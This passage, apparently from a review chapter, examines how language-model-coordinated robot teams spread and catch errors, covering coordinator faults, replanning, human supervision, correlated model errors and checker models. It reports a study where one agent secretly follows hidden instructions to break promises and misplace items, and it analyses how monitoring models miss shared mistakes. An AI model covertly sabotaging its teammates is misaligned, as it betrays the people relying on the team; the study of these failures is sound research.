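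The second route helped only if the fault occurred after the worker had produced its results. When the results were lost on their way to the verifying agent or supervisor, the flat arrangement's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than the other arrangements'. The difference was at most half a point when the request to the worker was lost, because the worker had nothing to send by either route.

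In the main experiment, one of the six types of fault affected the request and the other five affected the worker's results. The average gap would have been smaller if more of the faults had affected the request.

The scoring was also strict. For some tasks, the final answer had to include the right supporting evidence. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing. The 3% figure therefore doesn't mean the agents gave a wrong answer 97% of the time.

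A second chance to observe could make up for lost information, as a second route could. On website administration tasks, the hierarchical arrangement still succeeded in 35% to 75% of matched runs, depending on the model, after a single observation disappeared. The worker could often look at the page again. The success rate was zero when the final results disappeared, by which time the worker had finished looking.

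Changing the language model helped much less than changing to the flat arrangement, because even a better model can't use evidence it doesn't receive. Changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while changing the arrangement rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%.

Of the failed runs with complete records, 20.7% continued after the damaged message without any immediate sign of a problem. When part of the message was missing, 76.2% did. Such a message still looks normal, so the next agent may accept it. When the worker's results disappeared completely, the failure was always visible immediately.

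The extra link barely reduced these silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the sequential arrangement and 16.6% with the flat one. The flat arrangement prevented many of the other failures, so silent ones made up about half of the remaining failures. A backup route can replace a lost message, but the receiver may have no reason to use the backup if a damaged message looks complete.

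### How a coordinator can both contain and spread errors

The two studies looked at errors in different places. In Kim and colleagues' study, the coordinator received the workers' results and could compare them. Zhou and colleagues damaged the messages, including those the supervisor needed for its decision. A coordinator can catch a worker's error if it receives good information, but a broken link or its own mistake can affect every worker that relies on it.

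The earlier arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose the coordinator catches and corrects 80% of the robots' errors, so that each robot's part ends up right with probability 0.99 instead of 0.95. The team's success rate rises from 69% to

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.79

The coordinator can't raise the success rate above 81% by checking the robots better unless something also catches its own errors in dividing the job into tasks and assigning them. If it also loses a message essential to the whole job in 5% of cases, independently of the other errors, the rate falls to about 75%.

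In ten of the 59 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied from one system, the managing agent gave its team a garbled description of the task or a different task altogether. The other agents never saw the real question, so even perfect work on the task they received could not have answered it.

Kim and colleagues found another example in planning tasks based on the game Minecraft. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The coordinator split this work among three agents, although only the crafting needed an agent. The workers could do their assigned jobs well and still waste much of the team's limited computing budget. The success rate on these tasks was 28% with a central coordinator and 57% with a single agent.

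How far a coordinator's error spreads also depends on the job. If three robots are inspecting separate rooms, a wrong instruction to one spoils one inspection, but sending all three to the wrong floor spoils the whole job. In the meeting room, the subtasks depend on each other, so a false "vacuuming finished" message from one robot can lead the coordinator to give another a wrong instruction.

Neither study involved robots, so the percentages may not carry over. Robots have one advantage, because a drone can often look at the room again when a message is lost. But their mistakes change the room itself, so if the arm robot throws away a signed contract, correcting the shared state won't bring it back.

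A second route would help the office team only if it carried the right information. Suppose the drone sends its pictures directly to a separate program that makes the final check, so the coordinator can't misreport them. The program would correctly count six chairs, but it would still approve the room if its target also came from the coordinator's plan. To catch the mistake, it would also have to read the number of participants directly from the calendar entry.

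## How can a team notice and repair a bad plan during the work?

A final check against the calendar would reveal the missing chairs, but only after the robots had finished. To repair the plan sooner, the team has to notice the problem during the work.

### Failed actions and wrong goals

If the arm robot drops a cup, it can often detect the failure because its gripper is empty. But it has no failure to report if it puts out six chairs instead of eight, so someone or something has to compare the result with the original instruction or the calendar.

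*Guardian* (2025) uses vision-language models to detect failures in robots' handling of objects. The model judges an action from a description of the subtask and pictures from before and after it. It judges a plan from the instruction, the whole plan and a picture of the scene at the start.

Actions often fail even when the plan is right. In *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026), a service robot had a correct plan for all ten test tasks but fully completed only six, because it had trouble recognising objects, detecting people and navigating. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) sorts 301 unmet goals in household tasks by cause and finds that execution was the hardest part, especially handling objects.

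The usual remedy is to have each action return "success" or "failure", so that the language model can use the result to choose the next action. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) adds a remote operator who steps in when a robot fails at a physical action. The model then continues from the new situation.

That doesn't help when a robot waiter delivers the wrong drink and reports success. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, gave customers a tablet with a single button to press in such cases. The button signals only that something has failed, so GPT-4o has to work out what went wrong from the order and a list of the robot's actions so far.

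The robot succeeded in 21 of 38 tasks without the button (55%) and 43 of 50 with it (86%). The button explains only about half of that difference. Customers used it eight times and the robot recovered each time, so without it the robot would have succeeded in 35 of 50 tasks (70%). The rest may reflect differences between the two groups of customers, who took part in separate experiments.

Seven tasks still failed, apparently without anyone pressing the button. Customers therefore caught only about half of the mistakes, even though they were watching closely. Terashima and colleagues expect people to catch fewer in ordinary use.

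### Replanning after an unexpected event

Robots can also watch for problems in each other's work. In CoMuRoS, the system from *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, a robot can report anything it sees that might affect the team, whereas COHERENT's robots report on the subtask they have just attempted. The first version appeared in November 2025, and Borate, Rai B and colleagues (2026) later published a longer account with more tests, *CoMuRoS*.

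The system works in four steps:

1. A central model, the task manager, assigns the subtasks. It decides whether the robots can work independently, must take turns or must move together, and it rejects jobs that the team can't do.
2. Each robot's own model writes a short Python program from the robot's basic functions, such as finding or reaching an object.
3. During the work, software on the robots looks for events. For example, a vision-language model can examine short video clips together with the recent chat, and judge whether the scene could affect any robot's task. If so, it sends a description to the task manager.
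4. The task manager stops the robots involved, marks their unfinished tasks as interrupted, and writes a new plan that includes those tasks if they still matter.

There were four kinds of trial with physical robots:

| Trial | What the team had to do | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Lost object | Recover an object that someone knocked off a robot dog | 9 of 10 |
| Distraction | Ignore an unrelated object thrown in front of a robot | 10 of 10 |
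| Transport | Push a ball into a box and deliver it | 8 of 8 |
| Missed box | Ask a person for help when the ball lands outside the box | 5 of 5 |

In the first trial, the robots recovered a lost object, although nobody had programmed this particular rescue. A small wheeled robot saw the object and reported it. A second wheeled robot, which had an arm, was on its way to a bottle but stopped to pick up the object. The robot dog had to sit down for the handover because the arm couldn't reach its back while it stood. The dog then finished its delivery, and the arm robot went back to the bottle.

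The one failure happened because the new plan had the dog walk on before the object was secure. CoMuRoS's task manager infers the order of steps from the situation instead of storing dependencies in a graph. This makes it easier to handle events that engineers didn't foresee, but a stored rule that the object must be secure before the dog moves could have prevented this mistake.

In the transport trials, an arm pushed the ball off a table into a box carried by three mobile robots. For the last set of trials, the researchers moved the table slightly so that the ball missed the box. No robot could pick up the ball, so the task manager asked the user to put it in the box. Five successes are encouraging but not strong evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only 70% of the time would have about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of succeeding five times in a row.

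The distraction was also fairly easy to dismiss because it was red, the dog was carrying a green object, and the software in the lost-object trial found objects by colour. In an office, it would be harder to decide whether a bag near the emergency exit matters.

In a simulated hospital, two robot arms and a robot dog prepared and served a meal after the user said "I am hungry". When the user changed their mind partway through, the dog took the food back. In a simulated disaster, a drone reported a survivor's position, and the task manager passed it to a robot dog with a first-aid kit. The 2025 paper gives no success rates for these simulations.

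Borate and colleagues also ran a written test of replanning, in which the task manager received an instruction and then a description of an event. With Grok 3, the revised plans were correct in all cases across five scenarios in the first version, and in 94.8% of cases across 20 scenarios in the later version. They scored a revised plan only if the original plan was correct and the event was relevant. The test therefore shows that the task manager can adapt a good plan, but it doesn't show whether the task manager can recognise a bad one.

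### Missions without a fixed end

A system that waits for events can miss changes in places where no robot is looking. This matters most when a mission has no clear end, as in a disaster area where fires spread and people keep moving. Mendoza and colleagues designed their October 2026 system for such missions and made three main changes to the usual way of prompting a coordinator.

First, each prompt gives the coordinator a summary of the current situation instead of a growing history. The prompt repeats the mission and the robots' abilities, then lists what the team knows about each region, where the robots are, what they are doing, and which tasks have failed since the last prompt.

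Second, the coordinator can hand routine searching to an established algorithm and choose only which drones should search. The algorithm sends them from region to region, partly at random, so that over time they spend longer in the more important regions. This leaves the coordinator to plan rescues and other work that requires more judgement.

Third, the prompt shows how old the information is, including the average age and the regions that have gone longest without a visit. The system prompts the coordinator when a task fails, when something relevant changes on the map, or when all the robots have finished their subtasks, but old information alone doesn't trigger a new prompt.

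In one run, the team had seen people in two regions and sent a robot to escort one group. Later observations showed that both regions were empty and that two people were in a region next to one of them. The coordinator cancelled the escort, ordered a search around the two empty regions, and sent help to the new location.

The simulated city had 100 regions, and each run lasted 500 steps, or about 14 hours of mission time. These are averages over five runs with Claude Sonnet 5:

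| Version | People rescued | Prompts to the coordinator | Tokens (millions) | Average steps until rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 98.1% | 32.4 | 0.41 | 102 |
| Full history instead of a summary | 83.1% | 25.8 | 1.16 | 105 |
| No search algorithm | 93.1% | 62.0 | 0.89 | 82 |
| Adapted version of CoMuRoS | 32.5% | 14.2 | 0.45 | 90 |

Of the system's own parts, the summary made the biggest difference. When the coordinator was given the full history instead of the summary, it used almost three times as many tokens and rescued fewer people. This supports the view that old information can distract a model.

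The benefit of the search algorithm is less clear. It halved the number of prompts, but rescued people reached safety sooner without it. The difference in rescues is also small. Each run had about 35 people (about 14 groups averaging 2.5), so five percentage points over five runs is only about nine people.

Only one example supports giving the coordinator the age of its information. Without the age, the coordinator decided that the search was complete once robots had seen every region, and the team never found the last group. With it, the drones went back and found the group. The age shows when a robot last looked at a region, but not whether it saw correctly. If a drone misses someone, it reports the region as clear, and the search algorithm then sends drones there less often.

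The CoMuRoS result also needs caution. Mendoza and colleagues rebuilt its main mechanisms for their simulator but removed user chat and the model that judges whether events are relevant. CoMuRoS scored low mostly because its drones often escorted people instead of continuing to search. With fewer robots looking for changes, fewer events prompted the coordinator to replan.

### Asking a person when the agents disagree

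Planners like S-ATLAS request clarification before acting. *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also lets a person settle disagreements during the work. In this hybrid system, a central model assigns subtasks and each robot's agent checks whether its robot can do them. If a robot runs into trouble, such as a low battery or an obstacle, the central model requests an update from every robot and reassigns the work.

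The supervisor follows all this in a group chat, which shows the assignments, the robots' replies, any problems and the discussion of a new plan. Each robot's agent processes only the messages addressed to it, so the supervisor sees more of the conversation than any single robot. The supervisor can write to the whole team or to one robot, in the group chat or privately.

The simulated tests allowed much less contact. The agents consulted the supervisor only when a robot's agent and the central model disagreed about a reassignment. The supervisor could answer just once, with "yes" or "no". There were 50 tasks in five settings, such as a house and a shop, with ten runs of each:

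| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| Without the supervisor | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| Without the supervisor or the robots' checks | 76.6% | 24.2 |

The supervisor raised the success rate from 88.2% to 92.4%, a gain of 4.2 percentage points, or about 21 more successful runs out of 500. The paper's figure of 4.76% is the relative increase. The robots' own checks added 11.6 points, nearly three times as much. Without the supervisor, HMCF did about as well as HMAS-2, the central planner that takes objections from the robots, which succeeded in 88% of runs.

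These results are probably close to the best that such brief answers can achieve, because the supervisor was a robotics expert who knew the simulator and always answered correctly. Each answer counted as one step, however long it took, but robots in an office might have to wait until someone is available to answer.

The agents would also have no reason to ask about the plan for six chairs if they both accepted it. A supervisor reading the chat might notice the wrong number, but the simulated tests didn't let a person step in unless asked.

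In a trial with real robots, the team had to find all the apples in a laboratory. When a small rover met an obstacle, the central model sent a larger rover and gave the small one another area. None of the robots could reach the apples directly, so the team asked the supervisor for help, and together they found all the apples. The paper doesn't give a success rate for this kind of task.

### When a teammate causes the problem

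Sometimes the plan is sound, but one robot doesn't follow its part. The others have to identify the problem and reorganise around it. Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied this in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, using 720 episodes of a cooking game. Four language-model agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini in the main experiment, had three minutes to make as many soups as possible and could chat while they worked.

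In three-quarters of the episodes, Player 2 had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time, in one of three ways. It broke promises, took over other players' jobs, or left half-finished ingredients on tables far from where they were needed. The other players couldn't change this behaviour, so they could recover only by working around it.

The researchers checked whether a message named Player 2 and whether the same message also described what was wrong. These results are from 90 episodes for each kind of misbehaviour:

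| Player 2's behaviour | Teams that named Player 2 | Teams that also described the problem in the same message | Average soups if they only named Player 2 | Average soups if they did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke promises | 90% | 61% | about 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Took over jobs | 88% | 54% | about 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Misplaced ingredients | 97% | 31% | about 4.6 | 5.0 |

The averages for teams that only named Player 2 are estimates from the published figures.

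Broken promises were the easiest to deal with, because a player could compare what Player 2 had said with what it did next. In almost half of the correcting messages, the speaker said it would change its own work, for example by doing the job itself. Serving clearly increased after these teams noticed the problem.

Misplaced ingredients were much harder to diagnose. The other players saw that tomato slices were missing but not that Player 2 had left them on a distant table several steps earlier. In 64 of the 90 episodes, they repeated the same request without adding information. These teams recovered little, even though nearly all of them named Player 2.

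Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming Player 2 and explaining the problem in the same message. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because the three kinds of misbehaviour also differ in how much damage they do and how easily a team can work around them. For two of the three kinds, teams that did both made only about half a soup more. Players also got no credit if they named Player 2 in one message and explained the problem in the next.

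In a robot team, problem reports should be specific enough for the coordinator to identify what to change. In the meeting room, "the cleaning robot is causing problems" is too vague, so a better report would be "the cleaning robot has stopped under the table, and the chairs can't go back."

### The price of watching for mistakes

More monitoring can hurt a team that is working well. In some episodes, Heo and colleagues told the agents to identify who was causing problems as well as point the problems out. This raised the average from 2.7 to 4.8 soups when Player 2 misplaced ingredients. In teams with no misbehaving player, it cut the average from 8.0 to 5.0. The agents treated ordinary delays as someone's fault, and each complaint interrupted both the speaker and the player it addressed.

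By these figures, stronger monitoring gains 2.1 soups when Player 2 misplaces ingredients and loses 3.0 when nobody misbehaves. If p is the share of teams with such a player, and the other teams have no fault, the gains and losses balance when

2.1p = 3.0(1 − p)

p = 3.0 / 5.1 ≈ 0.59

The stronger instructions would therefore pay off only if more than about 59% of teams had this problem.

Even that may overstate the benefit. The comparison used 30 pairs of episodes for each condition. Elsewhere, the paper reports averages over 90 episodes with ordinary monitoring. Teams made 4.7 soups when ingredients were misplaced and 7.4 when there was no misbehaviour. Compared with those averages, the benefit almost disappears, but the harm to teams with no misbehaviour is still large.

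Needless replanning can also delay the work. If CoMuRoS wrongly treats an event as relevant, it can stop robots that were doing useful work. But teams also lose time when they replan too rarely. When Mendoza and colleagues prompted their coordinator only at fixed intervals, it needed 10 prompts instead of about 32 and used a third of the tokens, but rescues took an average of 35 steps longer, or nearly an hour of mission time.

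Another difficulty is that the coordinator often judges its own plan. *VerifyLLM* (2025) uses a language model to check a robot's plan for missing, unnecessary and badly ordered steps before work starts. Three simpler methods all received the same score for missing actions. The paper suggests that all three, including one that had the model reason step by step, have a basic weakness in noticing absent prerequisites. A coordinator that left out a step when writing the plan may miss it again when reviewing it.

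The robots' reports may not help, because each robot's model may evaluate an event by whether it affects the robot's existing tasks. If the arm robot's task is to put back six chairs, it may not report the two left against the wall, because they don't get in its way.

Checking the plan against the calendar can be cheap if it happens at the right moment. Correcting the chairs after the inspection takes 5.5 minutes, or 330 seconds, counting the two extra chairs and the repeated flight. Suppose the coordinator can reread the calendar in 10 seconds just before the chairs go back, and that this always reveals the mistake. Even if the whole team has to wait, the check saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong number is above

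10 / 330 ≈ 3%

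## Do several robots protect against a mistake they all share?

Rereading the calendar can catch a wrong number of chairs, but not a hazard that the calendar doesn't mention. Suppose a loose cable lies across the floor of the meeting room, where all three robots can see it. The coordinator could have each robot inspect the room, so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers call this redundancy, which means that several components do the same job and the system fails only if all of them fail.

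If each robot misses the cable 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it with probability

0.1³ = 0.001

or once in 1,000 cases. But the robots don't decide for themselves what to look for. The coordinator sends them all the same checklist. Suppose that 10% of the time it forgets to include hazards on the floor, so no robot reports the cable. The chance of missing the cable is then

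0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009

or about 10.1%, roughly a hundred times higher. With ten robots, the team would still miss it 10% of the time. The same goes for three much better robots that each overlook only 1% of hazards. Halving the number of wrong checklists would help far more, because it would bring the rate down to about 5.1%.

The office team has no redundancy for some checks. Only the drone can see the tabletop, so if it misses a cup, no other robot can find it.

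### The beta-factor model

The wrong checklist leads to a common-cause failure, the failure of several components at once because of one shared cause. Nuclear engineers have to allow for such failures when a plant relies on several similar pumps. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, includes a simple way to calculate their effect, the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability, Q_t, into two parts:

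Q_t = (1 − β)Q_t + βQ_t

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures of the whole group at once. So β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a system has three components and needs only one of them to work, it fails with a probability of about

((1 − β)Q_t)³ + βQ_t

Suppose each robot misses the cable 10% of the time and only a tenth of those misses have a common cause. All three then miss it with probability

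0.09³ + 0.01 ≈ 0.011

which is already about ten times the rate for independent misses. In the checklist example, β is much larger. Each robot fails to report the cable in 19% of cases (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), and the checklist accounts for 10 of those 19 percentage points, so β is about 0.53.

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause always disables the whole group, so it can't represent a table leg that hides the cable from the two robots on the floor but not from the drone. The NRC uses a more detailed model for its own analyses, but it says the beta-factor model can still be useful when there is little information about common causes. There is little such information for robot teams run by language models.

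### What the robots have in common

According to the NRC, components are more likely to fail together if they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Robots that rely on language models can share a mistake in three main ways:

- All the robots follow one plan. If the checklist leaves out the floor, giving each robot a different language model helps only if one of those models questions the checklist.
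- Separate robots run the same model. Even if each robot's agent writes its own checklist, they may all forget the floor. Copies of one vision model may also all label a signed contract as litter.
- The robots run different models with similar errors. Two companies may train their models on much of the same text, and both models may then forget the floor.

A second model that checks the coordinator's plan can have the same weaknesses. It may overlook the same missing item, whether it is a copy of the coordinator's model or a model from another company.

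In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors. Keeping the robots from exchanging messages could prevent conformity bias, but copies of the same model can still make the same mistake independently.

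### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this with answers from two public leaderboards. For pairs of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both had answered wrongly. They left out correct answers because two accurate models will agree on most questions by being right.

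| Leaderboard | Models | Multiple-choice questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairs. The researchers rated 450 of these pairs themselves, and the models tended to deviate from the human ratings in the same direction.

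Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company, used the same base architecture, were of similar size or were both more accurate. On Helm, the estimated rate of choosing the same wrong answer was about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company than for two from different companies. It was about 14 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, a shared company (7 points) or architecture (8 points) had a slightly larger estimated effect than accuracy (5 points).

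A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

These figures don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time. Accurate models make fewer errors, so they may fail together less often even if their remaining errors are more alike. Those errors may also come from questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

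### Using a second model as a checker

Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judge's own answers served as the answer key, so it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The judges therefore overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, which got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge had got wrong.

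A model that checks the coordinator's work can approve mistakes for the same reason. Suppose the coordinator writes 100 checklists, ten of them wrong, and the checker writes its own version of each for comparison. Suppose the checker is also wrong in five of those ten cases. If it makes the same mistake as the coordinator in 60% of the five, the figure from the Helm data, three wrong checklists pass. In the other seven cases the two versions disagree, and someone can investigate. All the numbers except the 60% are invented.

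The checker should write its version before it sees the coordinator's. Otherwise it may just accept a checklist that looks complete.

### How many independent robots is a team worth?

A standard formula estimates how many independent agents a group is worth when it combines its members' judgements:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation of their errors. The group counts as N independent agents if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), and as one agent if they always make the same errors (ρ = 1).

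Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, used this formula to study forecasting by language models. In a prediction market, participants bet on what is true, and the price serves as the group's forecast. In their simulated market, agents chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

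The researchers measured the correlation with four small models from different developers. It averaged 0.679 between copies of the same model and 0.396 between different models. Ten agents therefore count as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

independent agents if they all run the same model, and as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.396) ≈ 2.2

if they run different models.

Adding more copies hardly helps, because N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 for copies of one model. In markets with 5 to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, below the 70.2% that a single copy reached.

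Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that makes a model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. They tested a small and a large version of Tulu 3, an open model, before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one.

Changing the prompts is a simpler remedy than adding a second model. When ten copies of the model were given different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random, by different amounts, lowered it to 0.45 but also reduced accuracy by 4.4%. All these correlations may be unusually high, because TruthfulQA deliberately tests for mistakes that are common in the text models learn from.

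To see what such correlations could mean for the cable, assume that in a share ρ of cases the robots all succeed or fail together, and that in the rest they act independently. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses this assumption for groups of language-model agents, and it closely resembles the beta-factor model. If each of three robots misses the cable with probability p, all three miss it with probability

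ρp + (1 − ρ)p³

With p = 10% and a correct checklist, this gives:

| Robots' models | ρ | All three robots miss the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 0.1% |
| Different models | 0.396 | 4.0% |
| Same model | 0.679 | 6.8% |
| Identical errors | 1 | 10.0% |

The correlations come from quiz questions, so the table is only an illustration. But it suggests that three robots with different models could be well worth having, since they would miss the cable less than half as often as one robot. They would still be far less reliable than three robots whose mistakes were independent.

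### What an average correlation leaves out

The failure rate can exceed the upper limit that *The Six Sigma Agent* gives in its formula. Suppose each of three robots misses 10% of hazards, and any two both miss 1%. The misses of any two robots are then independent, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But if every pair misses the same 1%, all three robots miss it together, which is ten times the 0.1% that the formula gives for ρ = 0.

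Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real data. When 67 language models from 21 providers were given 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few shared failures, but Chen estimates that shared failures were 1.7 to 3.4 times as common as predicted.

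Voting, or any other way of choosing among these models' answers, could not have solved those 17 problems, because none of the models answered them correctly. For a robot team, counting how often all the robots miss the same defect would therefore be more informative than averaging the correlations between pairs of robots.

### Does it help to change providers?

In a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.528 between models from the same provider and 0.459 between models from different providers. On a harder set of questions, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. These differences are much smaller than the one Begin and colleagues found, but their study compared different models with copies of the same model. Replacing a copy with a different model seems to help considerably, while the new model's provider matters less.

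Models from different providers also made highly correlated errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so by the formula the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

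Part of that correlation arises because Spiro defines error as the predicted probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had a mistaken belief about any particular event. The 0.77 correlation therefore probably overstates how often the models misjudge events in the same way.

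*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models in 64 simulated trading situations. The researchers looked at the part of each model's trades that the gap between the price and the true value didn't explain. This part was more similar among more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. However, seven models form only 21 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a small effect of the provider. The researchers also calculated that even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance of the group's average by only about half.

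Software tests give somewhat different results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure than weaker ones. But even the least similar pair of models failed together more often than chance would predict, and repeated attempts by one model remained very similar. Changing the programming language does not eliminate shared failures either. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 81 of 146 pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same tests.

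Combining versions can still be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It recommends measuring how similar the models' failures are, rather than assuming that models from different companies fail differently, and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes.

It may be possible to choose models that are less likely to fail together before seeing them fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected ordinary written answers from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair's texts shared, beyond the characters they used. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. After a correction for chance, pairs with the most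 different texts scored about half as high on shared failure as pairs with the most similar texts (0.086 against 0.167). The link was modest, and even the most different pairs failed together more than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a team more reliable.

### Evidence from simulated teams

The measurements so far come from question answering, forecasting, markets and software, so they don't show how often robots would miss the same cable. Robots look at a room from different positions, which may make their errors less similar, but they may also share poor lighting and an outdated map.

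Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, come closer to a robot team. They studied programs that infer what their teammates want or can do and then act on it. The tests used simulated task assignment, a foraging game and the card game Hanabi. They measured how often a model misread a teammate about whom it had evidence, and how often three observers all misread the same one:

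| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One observer is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three observers are wrong | 16% | 9% |
| All three would be wrong if their errors were independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate of all three observers being wrong together fell by less than half. By these figures, when one Opus 5.5 observer was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times out of five. Better models can therefore make each robot more reliable without making a second and third observer much more useful.

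These were simulations without physical robots, and nobody seems to have measured shared errors in a real team yet. The tests of CoMuRoS suggest a way to do this. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* scored the plans of eight language models on 22 multi-robot scenarios, from beach cleaning to fire rescue. Counting the scenarios in which all eight models make the same planning mistake would show how much protection a second model could offer.

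### Why a shared plan is still useful

Shared errors aren't always harmful, as the earlier calculation of the team's success rate showed. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. Applied to two robots, the chance of failure depends on whether the robots check each other or do a job together:

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The team fails only if both robots are wrong, as in checking | 4% | 20% |
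| The team fails if either robot is wrong, as in joint work | 36% | 20% |

The lower failure rate in joint work is a good argument for giving the robots one interpretation of the instruction. Suppose each of three robots' models has an 80% chance of understanding "ready" as the person meant it. If they interpret it independently, all three are right only

0.8³ ≈ 51%

of the time. If they all follow one interpretation with the same accuracy, the figure is 80%.

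Robots that make more of their own decisions can also get in each other's way. *DynaHMRC* reports several robots starting to act on the same object at once and conflicting or undoing each other's work, even though the team had a leader with an overall plan.

The Hanabi results only partly match the table. When observers could make up for each other's mistakes, shared errors hurt the team, as Beaumaster and Schrater had predicted. They also predicted that shared errors would help in a version where a single mistake can end the game, but the benefits and harm cancelled out. Real jobs often mix joint work and checking in the same way, so neither the benefits nor the harm is certain to be greater.

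In the trading simulation, too, similar behaviour was useful as long as the agents had good information. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders that acted at random. But when every agent received the same false commentary, pricing errors rose to five to seven times those of a market with only random traders. The team in the meeting room therefore needs a way to test the shared plan that doesn't depend on the plan itself.

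### Adding differences without losing the plan

One option is to use different sensors, such as a bump sensor on the cleaning robot that detects obstacles without needing a vision model to recognise them. If the robot automatically reports every unexpected obstacle, it may find the cable even when the checklist leaves out the floor. This protects against errors of perception but not against a misunderstood instruction, because a sensor can't determine whether the chairs should be in rows.

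Rule-based checks, such as comparing the plan with the calendar, can also fail for different reasons than a language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that a second language model is still a learned checker and can share weaknesses with the first. Another rule could require the robots to put loose papers in a tray instead of the bin, which would save the signed contract even if all three robots labelled it as litter. Engineers can forget a rule, but their omissions may differ from the model's errors.

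Where a program gets its information matters as much as how it works. The scheduler in *FLEET*, for example, keeps the robots on a single schedule but can't add an inspection that the language model left out.

The office team would probably benefit most from a separate test of the goal. Before the work starts, a second model could receive the instruction and the calendar, but not the coordinator's plan, and list what must be true of the finished room. If its list differs from the coordinator's, the system can ask the person which is right. The robots stay consistent with one another because they receive only the resulting plan. At the end, a program checks the drone's pictures against the second model's list.

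A different model would be better for this than a copy of the coordinator's. But even a copy might catch some mistakes, because it starts from the original instruction and isn't given the wrong plan. The drawback is an occasional needless question when the coordinator is right and the second model is wrong.

The two models would still rely on the same calendar. If someone had typed six participants instead of eight, both models would list six chairs, and so would a program that reads the same entry. To find that mistake, the team would need another source, such as the replies to the invitation or the meeting's organiser.
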